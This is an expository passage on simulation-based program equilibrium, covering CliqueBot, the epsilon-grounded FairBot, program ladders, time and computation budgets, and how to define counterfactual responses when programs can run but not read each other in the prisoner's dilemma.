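# Simulation-based program equilibrium: programs that can run each other but not read each other's code

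## What does it mean to run an opponent's program without reading it?

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which each player submits a computer program that chooses a move for them. Before choosing, each program gets some access to the other players' programs. In most of the literature, it receives their full source code. In simulation-based program equilibrium, a program uses its opponent only by running it and reacting to the move it outputs. In the strictest version, the rules hide the code, so a program can only run its opponent.

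### The prisoner's dilemma, played by programs

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each make one choice at the same time. A player can cooperate (C), which gives the other player 3, or defect (D), which gives the defector 1. Each player cares only about their own payoff. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

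A player receives whatever the other gives either way, so taking the 1 always leaves them better off by exactly 1. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of the payoffs rather than their exact sizes: the lone defector does best, then mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, and the lone cooperator does worst (here 4 > 3 > 1 > 0).

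A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could get 4 by defecting.

Suppose Ana now submits a program p and Ben submits a program q. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(p‖q) for the move that p makes when it receives q as its opponent. Ana's move is then run(p‖q), Ben's move is run(q‖p), and the table above gives their payoffs. Choosing programs is itself a game, called the program game, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game. Players can still commit to either of the original moves by submitting DefectBot, which defects against everybody, or CooperateBot, which cooperates with everybody. Two DefectBots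 are still in equilibrium, but players hope that the program game also has better equilibria.

The rules must first settle whether a program can refer to its own code. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that it can, and adds that this assumption makes no difference because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text (a "quine"). The rules must also settle what happens when a program never finishes, which becomes the central difficulty once programs start running each other. Oesterheld's note suggests either admitting only programs that are sure to halt or counting a program that runs forever as having defected. According to *Program equilibria and discounted computation time* (2009), Tennenholtz, who gave program equilibrium its name, admitted only "loop-free" programs, which always halt.

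The best-known program in the field is CliqueBot. It cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If Ana submits CliqueBot, Ben earns 3 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting any other text, because her program would then defect. The same is true for Ana if Ben submits CliqueBot, so when both submit it, neither can gain by switching. They cooperate even though they play only once, with no contract and no chance to retaliate later.

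McAfee described the setting in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998, all before Tennenholtz's 2004 paper. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that people reinvented the idea about three times and that the early papers all arrived at the same program, CliqueBot. Filan pointed out that CliqueBot is slightly odd because it makes no calculation about payoffs. It compares two files and acts on the result, and the people who chose to submit it did any strategic reasoning beforehand.

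### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) went beyond the prisoner's dilemma and proved a result for games in general. Game theorists call it a folk theorem, after a family of older results about repeated games. Under the theorem, a set of payoffs, one number per player, can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions.

The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some combination of strategies produces them. They must also be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minimax payoff. That is the most a player can secure when all the others act to hold that player down:

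minimax payoff of player i = min over the others' strategies of ( max over i's own moves of i's payoff )

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Ben cooperates with probability q. Ana receives 3q from him on average, and her best reply is to defect, which adds 1, for a total of 3q + 1. Ben minimizes this total by setting q to zero, which leaves her with 1. So the minimax payoff is 1 for each player, the same as under mutual defection.

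The proof that good payoffs are reachable uses a slightly generalised CliqueBot. The players agree on a program text, and each program checks whether its opponent's text matches. If it does, the program plays its part of the plan. Otherwise, it plays whatever punishes the opponent most. A player who deviates gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no better than what the plan offered. Equilibrium payoffs also have a lower limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, no player gets less than 1 in equilibrium, because they could switch to DefectBot, which earns at least 1 against any program.

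This leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a lopsided deal in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. If Ben is the one who always cooperates, then with the payoffs above he earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Ana earns 3 from Ben's cooperation plus 0.4 from her own defections, or 3.4 in all. Ben can't improve on this, because any other program he submits makes Ana's program defect every time. Ana could cooperate as rarely as one time in three, which would leave Ben with exactly 1. If she cooperated less often than that, he would do better by submitting DefectBot.

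Oesterheld has mixed feelings about folk theorems. Many game theorists welcome them because they show that cooperation is possible. But they also allow every outcome in which somebody does only slightly better than under the worst punishment the others can inflict, and most games have many such outcomes. Filan added that players are less likely to settle on the same equilibrium when there are more of them.

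### One extra space

A more immediate problem is that CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, however trivially. Suppose Ana and Ben both mean to submit CliqueBot, but Ben's file contains one extra space. The comparison fails in both programs, so both defect, and Ana and Ben earn 1 each despite having the same intention. The same thing happens if Ana writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and Ben writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine a second version of CliqueBot written by someone from a different community, and the two versions always defect against each other.

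In a toy example, Ana and Ben can avoid this by agreeing on a file beforehand. Agreeing is much harder when different people write the programs years apart and the programs do much more than play this one game. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) therefore judged the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice.

The natural fix is a program that responds to what its opponent does rather than to how its opponent's code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) pursued this with programs that search for proofs about each other. They wanted programs that could cooperate without having identical code, but would never cooperate with an opponent that defects on them. The other approach is to run the opponent and observe what it does. Cooper and colleagues note that a program that uses its opponent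 only in this way responds identically to any two programs that behave the same.

"Robust" is still an informal term. When Oesterheld and coauthors presented their work at a conference, one game theorist found it strange that nobody had made robustness a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. Part of the difficulty is that robustness is hard to define in terms of behaviour. Filan noticed that the two spellings of CliqueBot behave differently if you consider every possible opponent. Given the first spelling as input, the first program cooperates and the second defects. A rule that programs with the same behaviour deserve the same treatment therefore doesn't cover the two CliqueBots, even though they are the reason people wanted such a rule.

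### Taking the code away

The simplest program that runs its opponent simulates the opponent playing against it, then makes the same move the opponent made. Against a copy of itself, this program never finishes, because each simulation starts another. Oesterheld fixed this by having the program cooperate without running the opponent with some small probability, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends.

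That instruction doesn't require reading the source code. If we withhold the code, we get what Oesterheld, talking to Filan, called a pure simulation game, in which programs can run each other and use the outputs but cannot read each other. CliqueBot cannot be written in such a game because there is no text to compare, and Tennenholtz's proof no longer applies.

A 2009 forum post presented this game as a puzzle in the form of a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each program receives two sealed objects, one representing itself and one representing its opponent. It cannot open them, but it can pass them to a perfect simulator, which plays one against the other and returns the resulting move. It can do this any number of times. The author also included a random number generator to give players some chance of avoiding infinite recursion. A program can simulate four matches: the opponent against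 itself, the opponent against the program, the program against the opponent, and the program against its own copy. The post asked whether anyone could write a program for this tournament that was better than "always defect". The author offered a family of candidates with adjustable probabilities and left it as an exercise to find out when one of them would cooperate with its own copy.

### What running can include

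Permission to run an opponent's program can include different abilities, depending on the rules of the game. A program that relies on one of these abilities is useless in a game whose rules don't grant it.

The most basic permission lets a program run its opponent in the actual match, with itself as the other player. If the opponent is deterministic, one finished run shows what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues even call a successful simulation a concrete computational proof of the simulated program's behaviour. If the opponent randomises, a run yields only a sample. An opponent that cooperates 95% of the time will usually return C, so a single C is poor evidence that it always will. Some models avoid this problem by assumption. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 construction, programs return their probabilities, which other programs can access directly, whereas in the model of Cooper and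 colleagues a run returns only one move.

A more permissive rule lets a program run its opponent against some third program, called a probe. For example, it could test how the opponent plays against DefectBot or CooperateBot. The sealed objects of 2009 do not allow this by themselves, because the player must also be permitted to give the simulator a program they wrote.

The rules might also allow call replacement. While Ana's program is running Ben's, Ben's program may call Ana's, and call replacement lets Ana's program intercept that call and supply a fixed result. Ana's program can run Ben's once with every such call returning C, and once with every call returning D. If Ben submitted CooperateBot, both runs return C, since CooperateBot never makes a call. If Ben submitted a program that copies the result of its call, the runs return C and D respectively. Unlike a probe with DefectBot, which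 gives Ben's program a different opponent, call replacement keeps Ana's program as the opponent and changes only the result of the call.

Whoever runs a program can also control its randomness. Cooper and colleagues model a program that randomises as a deterministic program that takes a long list of random numbers as part of its input. Whoever runs the program supplies the list, and so can choose it. The same list always produces the same move. More usefully, Ana's program can give identical lists to two different opponents. If both opponents use the first small number on the list to decide when to stop, they will stop at the same depth. Ana's program would not have this control if each opponent called an ordinary random number generator for itself.

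Last, the rules may let a program cut off a run that takes too long. Without this, a program can get stuck running an opponent that never halts, and it can't check for this beforehand because the code is hidden. But with a time limit, someone must decide how to treat a run that was cut off. If every program has the same budget of steps, an author can write an opponent that uses the whole budget, so no other program can finish running it and still have time to act on the result. A program that can measure its remaining time may also be able to tell a simulation from the real match and cooperate only in the simulation.

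What simulation can achieve depends on which of these permissions the programs have, so any claim about it must specify them. Cooper and colleagues show that when all programs can see a common list of random numbers, programs that run each other can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minimax payoff. When each program has only a private list, programs of this kind cannot sustain some of those payoffs, even in the same game.

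### Why anyone would hide the code

The most obvious reason a program might not be able to read its opponent's code is secrecy. Oesterheld told Filan that in practice one usually won't see an opponent's full source code, and that showing it may be undesirable because "you don't want to release all your secrets". Filan brought up automated trading, where programs already compete for money, and Oesterheld replied that traders usually don't want to reveal how their bots work. One trader's gain there is mostly another's loss, so explaining your program to a competitor only helps the competitor. Duclaux and colleagues add the case of a deployed AI model that outsiders can query but whose weights stay private.

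Their paper also describes what a program receives about its opponent as a belief, a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. With full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program. With no transparency, the belief is the same whoever the opponent is, and the players are back in the original game, where they defect. Black-box queries fall between these extremes. A program can use them to tell CooperateBot from DefectBot, but not to distinguish two programs that answer every query the same way.

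If full access to each other's code makes nearly every outcome an equilibrium, including very bad ones, restricted access might have the advantage of leaving fewer equilibria. Oesterheld raised this possibility and pointed to work in which programs observe only how similar they are to each other and, under some conditions, only good equilibria result. For pure simulation games, this is still only a hope. Which equilibria disappear would depend on what the programs are permitted to do, and the bad ones would not necessarily disappear first.

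Code can also be visible but of little use. Cooper and colleagues mention large neural networks, whose output it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about. A player facing one can read all its weights but will probably end up running it anyway.

### Hidden code and unread code

That last case is easy to confuse with a pure simulation game, where the rules forbid reading code. Here the rules allow it, but some players submit programs that don't do it. Most of the theorems about simulation, including those of Oesterheld and of Cooper and colleagues, concern games with visible code. The programs in these theorems receive the opponent's source code as input and only run it.

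When source code is visible, defining what it means to "only run" an opponent's program takes some care. Suppose Ana's program never opens Ben's file and only runs Ben's program against a third program, Spy, which cooperates if the fifth character of its opponent's source code is an "a" and defects otherwise. Suppose also that Ben's program is of Oesterheld's type: it occasionally cooperates outright, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Ben's program will then usually run Spy against Ben's program. Spy reads Ben's file and returns a move, which Ben's program copies and Ana's program receives. If that move is to defect, the fifth character cannot be an "a". Ana's program has then extracted a fact about the text of a file it never read, and with enough different spies it could extract more.

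Cooper and colleagues close this loophole with a definition. They call a program "simulationist" if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and if every program it runs them against is either one of the programs in the game or is itself simulationist. DefectBot qualifies because it uses no other programs, but Spy and any program that uses Spy do not. A pure simulation game doesn't need this definition, because Spy would receive a program it could run but not read, and so could not check the fifth character of its code.

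What does a theorem about visible code tell us about a game with hidden code? Positive results mostly carry over. Take two programs that form an equilibrium where code is visible, and that only run each other. Hide the code, but leave them the kinds of running they rely on. Ana and Ben can still submit both programs. Anyone hoping to deviate now has fewer programs to choose from, because the ones that read code are gone. So if no deviation was profitable before, none is profitable now. (This assumes that the hidden-code game does not come with new powers, such as call replacement, that would let somebody write a deviation that was impossible before.)

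Impossibility results do not carry over in the same way. An outcome may fail to be an equilibrium with visible code only because a player could profit by switching to a program that reads its opponent's code. If players cannot submit such a program, the outcome might be an equilibrium.

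## How can two programs that simulate each other ever stop?

The program that runs its opponent and copies the result fits on one line: return run(opponent ‖ me). Call it the plain copier.

The plain copier works well against simple opponents, defecting against DefectBot and cooperating with CooperateBot. It would also be enough for cooperation if the players submitted their programs one after the other. Suppose Ana submits the plain copier first, and Ben sees it before choosing his own program. Ana's program will make whatever move Ben's makes, so Ben is choosing between 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Oesterheld made this point to Filan, and added that it fails when both players submit at once. If Ben submits the plain copier too, the programs run each other forever, and under a rule that counts this as defection, Ana and Ben get 1 each.

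Nothing in this loop favours defection, though. If any copy in the chain returned C, the copy above it would also return C, and so on up to the real match. The loop never ends only because every copy runs another simulation before returning an action.

### A small chance of cooperating blindly

The small chance of cooperating blindly that Oesterheld added to the plain copier supplies this first move. He called the resulting program the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε (epsilon) is that chance, say 0.05:

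```
ε-grounded FairBot (opponent):
    draw a random number r between 0 and 1
    if r < ε:  return C
    otherwise: return run(opponent ‖ ε-grounded FairBot)
```

Suppose Ana and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.05. Ana's program draws 0.62, so it runs Ben's. Ben's simulated program draws 0.31, so it runs Ana's. This inner copy of Ana's program draws 0.02 and returns C. Ben's simulated program copies that C, and Ana's real program then copies it too.

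The chain survives n draws only if all n of them miss, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05, the chance of surviving 100 draws is about 0.6%. As n grows, the probability shrinks to zero, so the program halts with probability 1, although no fixed number of calls is certain to be enough. The average length is easy to find. The first further call happens with probability 1 − ε, the second with probability (1 − ε)², and so on, so the expected number of further calls is

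(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε

which is 19 when ε = 0.05 and 99 when ε = 0.01.

Ben's real program starts its own chain with its own random draws, and that chain may be much longer than Ana's. Every chain ends in C, however long it is, so both programs cooperate every time, not just in the 5% of cases where they do so blindly.

Only one of the two programs needs the random draw. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* allows one player's ε to be zero as long as the other's is positive. So if Ana submits the program above and Ben submits the plain copier, the match still ends. Only every second call can stop the chain, so Ana's program makes 38 further calls on average instead of 19.

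Filan thought the repeated calls were wasteful, since a smaller ε makes the programs run longer for the same answer, which is not true of programs that search for proofs. Oesterheld largely agreed, but pointed out that a clever compiler that recognised both programs could skip most of the work. It could draw the length of the chain directly from the right distribution and then apply each program's reaction in turn. Here every reaction is "copy", so the compiler could return C without making any calls. But this shortcut requires reading the code, so in a pure simulation game the programs have to make the calls.

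### Why defecting doesn't pay

Suppose Ana has submitted the ε-grounded FairBot and Ben is free to submit anything. Let p be the probability that Ben's program cooperates when it plays against Ana's. Ana's program cooperates blindly with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs Ben's program against Ana's, sees cooperation with probability p, and copies it. Ben therefore meets cooperation with probability

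ε + (1 − ε)p

Each time Ana's program cooperates, Ben receives 3. Each time his own program defects, he receives 1. His expected payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε)

Ben's expected payoff is linear in p, with slope 2 − 3ε. When ε is below 2/3, the slope is positive, so Ben does best by setting p to 1, which gives him exactly 3. At 2/3 he is indifferent, and above it he should always defect. The threshold is 2/3 because defecting gains Ben 1 for certain but loses him 3 if Ana's program simulates his, which it does with probability 1 − ε. Ana's program therefore has to simulate Ben's at least a third of the time for Ben to have no reason to defect.

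| ε | Further calls on average | Ben's payoff if he always defects | Ben's payoff if he always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.15 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 3 |

The same argument applies to Ana, so two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium when each ε is at most 2/3 and at least one is positive. An extra space in Ben's file would break the CliqueBot equilibrium but not this one, because any program that cooperates with Ana's earns Ben 3. Even CooperateBot earns him 3, although Ana could then earn 4 by switching to DefectBot.

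The derivation doesn't assume that Ben's program is simple. Suppose he submits a contrarian, which runs Ana's program and does the opposite. Then p = 1 − [ε + (1 − ε)p], which gives p = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), or about 0.49 when ε = 0.05. Ben earns about 2.05, well below 3.

Ben also gains nothing by making his program run forever. Ana's program would usually get stuck while running it. If the rules treat a stuck program as a defector, both programs defect except when Ana's cooperates without running Ben's, so Ben earns 1 + 3ε, the same as with DefectBot.

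But the derivation relies on Ben's program cooperating with the same probability p in Ana's simulation as in the real match. The program can't treat the two cases differently because it is given only its opponent and some random numbers. If it could also look at a clock, or at the list of programs waiting for a result, Ben could write it to cooperate in simulations and defect in the match. Ana's program would then always cooperate, and Ben would earn 4.

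### A repeated game inside a single match

Oesterheld compared his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded FairBot does the same within one match. The copy that cooperates without simulating anything plays the first round, the copy that ran it plays the second, and the program in the real match plays the last. A program's time step is its position in this imagined repeated game, so a program on time step 20 has 19 layers of simulation beneath it.

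Other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way. A strategy, written π, needs an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move. Oesterheld's general program, the εGroundedπBot, plugs them into the same two branches:

```
εGroundedπBot (opponent):
    with probability ε: return π's opening move
    otherwise: m = run(opponent ‖ εGroundedπBot)
               return π's reply to m
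```

If π instead opens with D and then copies, two such programs halt as before, but they always defect because every chain starts with a defection.

Oesterheld proved that a program of this kind is exactly as exploitable as the repeated-game strategy it came from. Exploitability, a measure from the literature on repeated games, is how much more the opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. Suppose a repeated game has a 5% chance of ending after each round, and Ana plays tit for tat against a player who always defects. Ana gets 0 and her opponent gets 4 in the first round, and both get 1 in each later round. The total gap is 4 and the game lasts 20 rounds on average, so the gap is 0.2 per round. In the program game with ε = 0.05, DefectBot earns 1.15 against Ana's program and Ana earns 0.95, which is also a gap of 0.2. In both cases the gap is 4ε.

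Ana may prefer a more forgiving strategy, for example one that answers half of all defections with cooperation. With ε = 0.05, Ben still does best by always cooperating, because a defection gains him 1 but loses him 3 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.43 on average. Ana could forgive almost 65% of defections before defecting became worthwhile for him. Tit for tat and this forgiving version are therefore both equilibrium strategies here, but the forgiving version does much worse against an opponent that doesn't cooperate. DefectBot now earns 2.58 against Ana, while she earns 0.48.

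Oesterheld suggested to Filan that in games with more than two moves, a program might reply by being slightly more cooperative than its opponent. Suppose each player can give any whole amount from 0 to 10, and both programs open by giving 0 and reply by giving one unit more than they saw. A program on time step 1 gives 0, one on time step 2 gives 1, and one on time step 11 or later gives the full 10. With ε = 0.05, about 60% of chains are long enough to reach 10. The small chance of stopping early leaves the players worse off here, because the opening move is no longer the one they hope to end with.

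Filan proposed a simpler method for games in general. The players pick a good outcome, and each program starts by playing its part in it. If the simulated opponent also plays its part, the program continues to do so. If not, the program either punishes the opponent or falls back on a move that is safe for its own player. Oesterheld guessed that the punishing version is probably enough to work out which equilibria exist, but he thought that a program meant to be robust in practice would sometimes move towards the opponent instead.

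### What one observation can't support

An εGroundedπBot observes only one move by its opponent, which rules out two of the most famous strategies for repeated games. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever, so it needs the opponent's entire history. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' moves from the previous round.

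Why not simply run more simulations? To learn its own previous move, a program could run itself against the opponent as well as running the opponent against itself. But then each call that doesn't stop at once starts two more calls, and each of those may start two more. Let h be the probability that the whole tree of calls eventually ends. It ends either because the first draw stops it or because both branches end:

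h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability of stopping is at most the smaller one. With ε = 0.05, that is about 5.3%, so roughly 19 matches in 20 never end. Raising ε to 1/2 or more would make matches end with probability 1, but the program would then cooperate blindly at least half the time, and DefectBot would earn at least 2.5 against it.

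More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that if each call starts more than one further call on average, there is a positive probability that the match never ends. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 already makes 0.95 further calls on average, so it could add a second call at most 5% of the time. In the exercise from the 2009 puzzle, a program with adjustable probabilities can cooperate with its own copy only if those probabilities keep the average number of new simulations per call to at most one. The same limit makes it harder to simulate two opponents at once.

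Even with two players, a single observation can be too little. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a trust game. Ana has 3, which she can keep or send to Ben. If she sends it, the amount doubles to 6, and Ben returns either 2 (greedy) or 4 (charitable). If Ben is charitable slightly more than half the time, Ana averages slightly more than 3 by sending, and Ben gets almost 3 instead of nothing. The 2019 program cannot sustain this arrangement. For Ana always to send, her program must send after seeing either move, because Ben makes both. But then Ben can be greedy every time and earn 4, since one greedy move doesn't show whether he is always greedy or only sometimes. The newer programs of Cooper and colleagues can sustain an outcome close to the original arrangement because they respond to a longer history.

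### Time limits and shrinking budgets

The random draw is not the only way to end a chain of simulations. But when code is visible, an organiser can't replace it just by admitting only programs that halt against their own copies. Two such programs can still run forever against each other, contrary to a conjecture made in the discussion of the 2009 puzzle. Suppose two programs differ only by one comment, and each cooperates if the opponent's text matches its own and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. Each halts against its own copy because the texts match, but when they play each other, the texts differ and the simulations never end.

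In the puzzle, the programs can't read each other's code, so that pair doesn't qualify. But another counterexample works without access to code. One program is DefectBot, which always defects. The other cooperates immediately with probability 1/2, and otherwise simulates its opponent repeatedly until the opponent cooperates. The second program halts against its own copy, since every simulation that finishes returns C. Against DefectBot, it runs forever with probability 1/2. So testing a program against itself can't ensure that it will halt against others.

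Real tournaments have used time limits. One that Filan entered, for short JavaScript programs, disqualified any program that ran too long. A program can also set a time limit itself. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post from August 2026, describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot's programmer is as willing to cooperate as Ana is, but the post notes that BudgetBot will time out against the ε-grounded FairBot as readily as against other slow opponents.

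How often BudgetBot defects by accident depends on ε. Suppose its limit leaves time for 50 of the random draws in Ana's program. If ε = 0.05, there is about an 8% chance that none of the 50 draws stops the chain of simulations, in which case BudgetBot defects. If ε = 0.01, that chance rises to about 60%. A smaller ε makes Ana's program cooperate with DefectBot less often, but it also makes the chains longer and accidental defections more frequent, so Ana has a reason not to make ε as small as possible.

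If BudgetBot instead cooperated when time ran out, it would protect opponents that are slow but willing to cooperate, but it would also let opponents exploit it by stalling. If the rules count a program that never halts as a defector, a program that loops forever would earn 4 against this version of BudgetBot.

A comment on the same post suggests giving each program a budget of computation steps, often called gas. A program that simulates another must give it part of its own budget, and the simulated program can do the same in turn. The budget shrinks at every level, so every chain of simulations ends, even between two plain copiers. The copiers only need a default move for when the remaining budget is too small to run another simulation. If the default is C, each copier in the chain copies it, and both players get 3.

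This is not an equilibrium if programs can measure their budgets. Say each real program starts with 1,000 steps, and Ana's program never gives a simulation more than 950. Ben can submit a program that defects if it has more than 950 steps and cooperates otherwise. Ana's program simulates it with at most 950 steps, gets C and cooperates, while Ben's real program defects and earns 4. Even if the budget is hidden, Ben's program may be able to test it by giving 960 steps to a dummy calculation of known length and checking whether it finishes, if the rules allow that.

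If the chain of simulations has a fixed maximum depth, a program at that depth must be in the real match, because nothing could be simulating it. The players are then in effect playing a repeated game with a known last round, where defection can't be punished. The random draw avoids this because the chain has no maximum length. Cooper and colleagues compare it to a repeated game that might end after any round, so that players never know which round is the last. They also note that the problem returns, in a milder form, if the programs' random numbers come from a seed of finite length. There would then be a highest possible time step, and a program that recognised it could safely defect. They hope that with a long enough seed, finding that step would take more effort than it was worth.

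### A ladder of programs

In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld described a scheme in which the programs contain no randomness at all. The player randomises instead, by choosing which program to submit. The choices form a ladder:

- Rung 0 is CooperateBot.
- Rung 1 runs the opponent against rung 0 and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates there.
- Rung 2 runs the opponent against rung 1 and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates there.

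Any two programs from the ladder halt against each other, because each simulation moves one of them down a rung. When rung 2 meets rung 2, the first runs the second against rung 1, which leads to rung 1 against rung 1, then rung 1 against rung 0, and finally rung 0 against rung 0. Rung 0 cooperates without running another program, and the programs above it all copy that result.

Suppose Ana picks one of the first three rungs with equal probability. Ben has to choose his program without knowing which she picked, but his program may be able to recognise the rung during the match. The table shows what he earns.

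| Ben's program | Against rung 0 | Against rung 1 | Against rung 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defects only against rung 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Defects only against rung 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Defects only against rung 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |

Defecting against rung 0 can hurt Ben, even though CooperateBot cooperates regardless. Ana may have submitted rung 1, which checks how Ben's program treats rung 0 and punishes it for defecting. Oesterheld gave this as one reason for a program not to defect automatically when it meets CooperateBot. In the same way, rung 2 punishes defection against rung 1. No rung punishes defection against rung 2, and a program that defects only against rung 2 earns Ben more than full cooperation does.

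Ana can reduce this weakness by making the top rung unlikely, but only up to a point. When Ben defects against a given rung, he gains 1 if Ana picked that rung and loses 3 if she picked the next one up. So each rung must be at least a third as likely as the one below it to deter him. With three rungs, the top one must have a probability of at least 1/13. To remove the weakness entirely, Ana needs a ladder with no top rung.

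Let Ana pick rung 0 with probability ε, and let each rung be 1 − ε times as likely as the one below. The condition then requires 1 − ε to be at least 1/3, so ε can be at most 2/3, the same threshold as for the ε-grounded FairBot. Ben's payoff is also the same, 1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε), where p is now his average probability of cooperating across the rungs. The ladder is the same scheme, except that Ana makes the random draws before she submits her program. Those draws determine how deep the simulation can go, so the program doesn't need to draw any numbers when it runs.

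Ana can also use the ladder against someone who has never heard of it. If Ben submits an ε-grounded FairBot and Ana submits rung 5, her program runs his against rung 4. His program either cooperates without simulating anything or runs rung 4 against his own program, in which case rung 4 runs his program against rung 3. This continues until Ben's program cooperates without simulating or the chain reaches CooperateBot. Either way, both submitted programs cooperate.

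When code is hidden, however, the ladder works only if the rules allow probes, because every rung above the lowest runs the opponent against a different program. The ε-grounded FairBot works even if the rules forbid probes.

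## Why is "what would you do if I defected?" easier to define when code can only be run?

An ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns its player 3, although defecting would earn 4. Ana might prefer a program that defects against opponents that would cooperate anyway, but still cooperates with those whose cooperation depends on hers. Her program would then have to establish whether Ben's would cooperate even if hers defected. Oesterheld told Filan that you would intuitively want to know this, and that it is difficult to find out apart from small tricks.

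In a repeated game, Ana could test how Ben responds to defection by defecting in, say, round 20 and seeing what he does in round 21. In a program game, her program makes only one move, so before she can write such a test, she has to decide what it would mean for that move to have been different.

### A premise that is false

Suppose Ana's program cooperates with Ben's. Both programs are fixed texts, so, leaving randomness aside, running hers against his returns C every time, and the statement "Ana's program defects against Ben's" is false. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. So "if Ana's program defects, Ben's cooperates" and "if Ana's program defects, Ben's defects" are both true, and Ana learns nothing about Ben's program from a proof of either.

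Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency* to show how this can lead to a bad decision. An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

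If there is a proof of the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", the agent will find it and take the 5. The first half of the sentence is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a system can prove that a proof of some sentence would make it true, then the system can prove the sentence itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof spurious, since the agent turns down the 10 because of a statement that is true only because it does so.

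The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Filan and Oesterheld briefly considered a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects", and otherwise defects. Oesterheld noticed that it cooperates with DefectBot, and in fact it cooperates with everybody. If the program found a proof, it would cooperate, so "I defect" would be false and the whole sentence would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists whoever the opponent is. Even against CooperateBot, the program proves "if I defect, my opponent defects".

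Filan suggested reversing the test, so that the program looks for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" and defects if it finds one. This is safer because finding the proof makes the premise true. The program defects against CooperateBot, as Ana wants. If the proof system proves only true things, the program finds no such proof against its own copy, because if it did, both copies would defect and the sentence would be false. It can then look for a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld at first thought this might work, but then saw an obstacle. To prove that this program cooperates, another program must first prove that this program's search for a reason to defect fails, and a consistent proof system can't prove that about its own proofs.

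Conditional probabilities have a similar problem. The probability that Ben's program cooperates, given that Ana's defects, is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that Ana's defects. If her program never defects, this is 0/0. A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but its value may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects terrible results from going right, because it would go right only if it were broken.

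Ana could avoid false premises by running Ben's program against DefectBot, which does defect. But DefectBot is a different program from hers, and when code is visible, that difference alone can change what Ben's program does. CliqueBot, for example, would defect against DefectBot only because DefectBot's code doesn't match its own, and it would defect against CooperateBot for the same reason.

### Fixing the answers to calls

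In a February 2026 conversation with Oesterheld, Filan couldn't see how to specify "a version of me that defects". He suggested that if he knew where in memory the opponent's program stored the output of his own, he could overwrite it, but he called this hacky and doubted that it was right. Oesterheld replied that some of these questions become easier to define if the rules limit how programs can access each other. His example was a pure simulation game, in which you could make every call to your program return a fixed move.

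To make this precise, let p be Ana's program, q Ben's program, and m a move. Write q[m] for the move that q returns under the following conditions:

- q plays against p, as in the real match.
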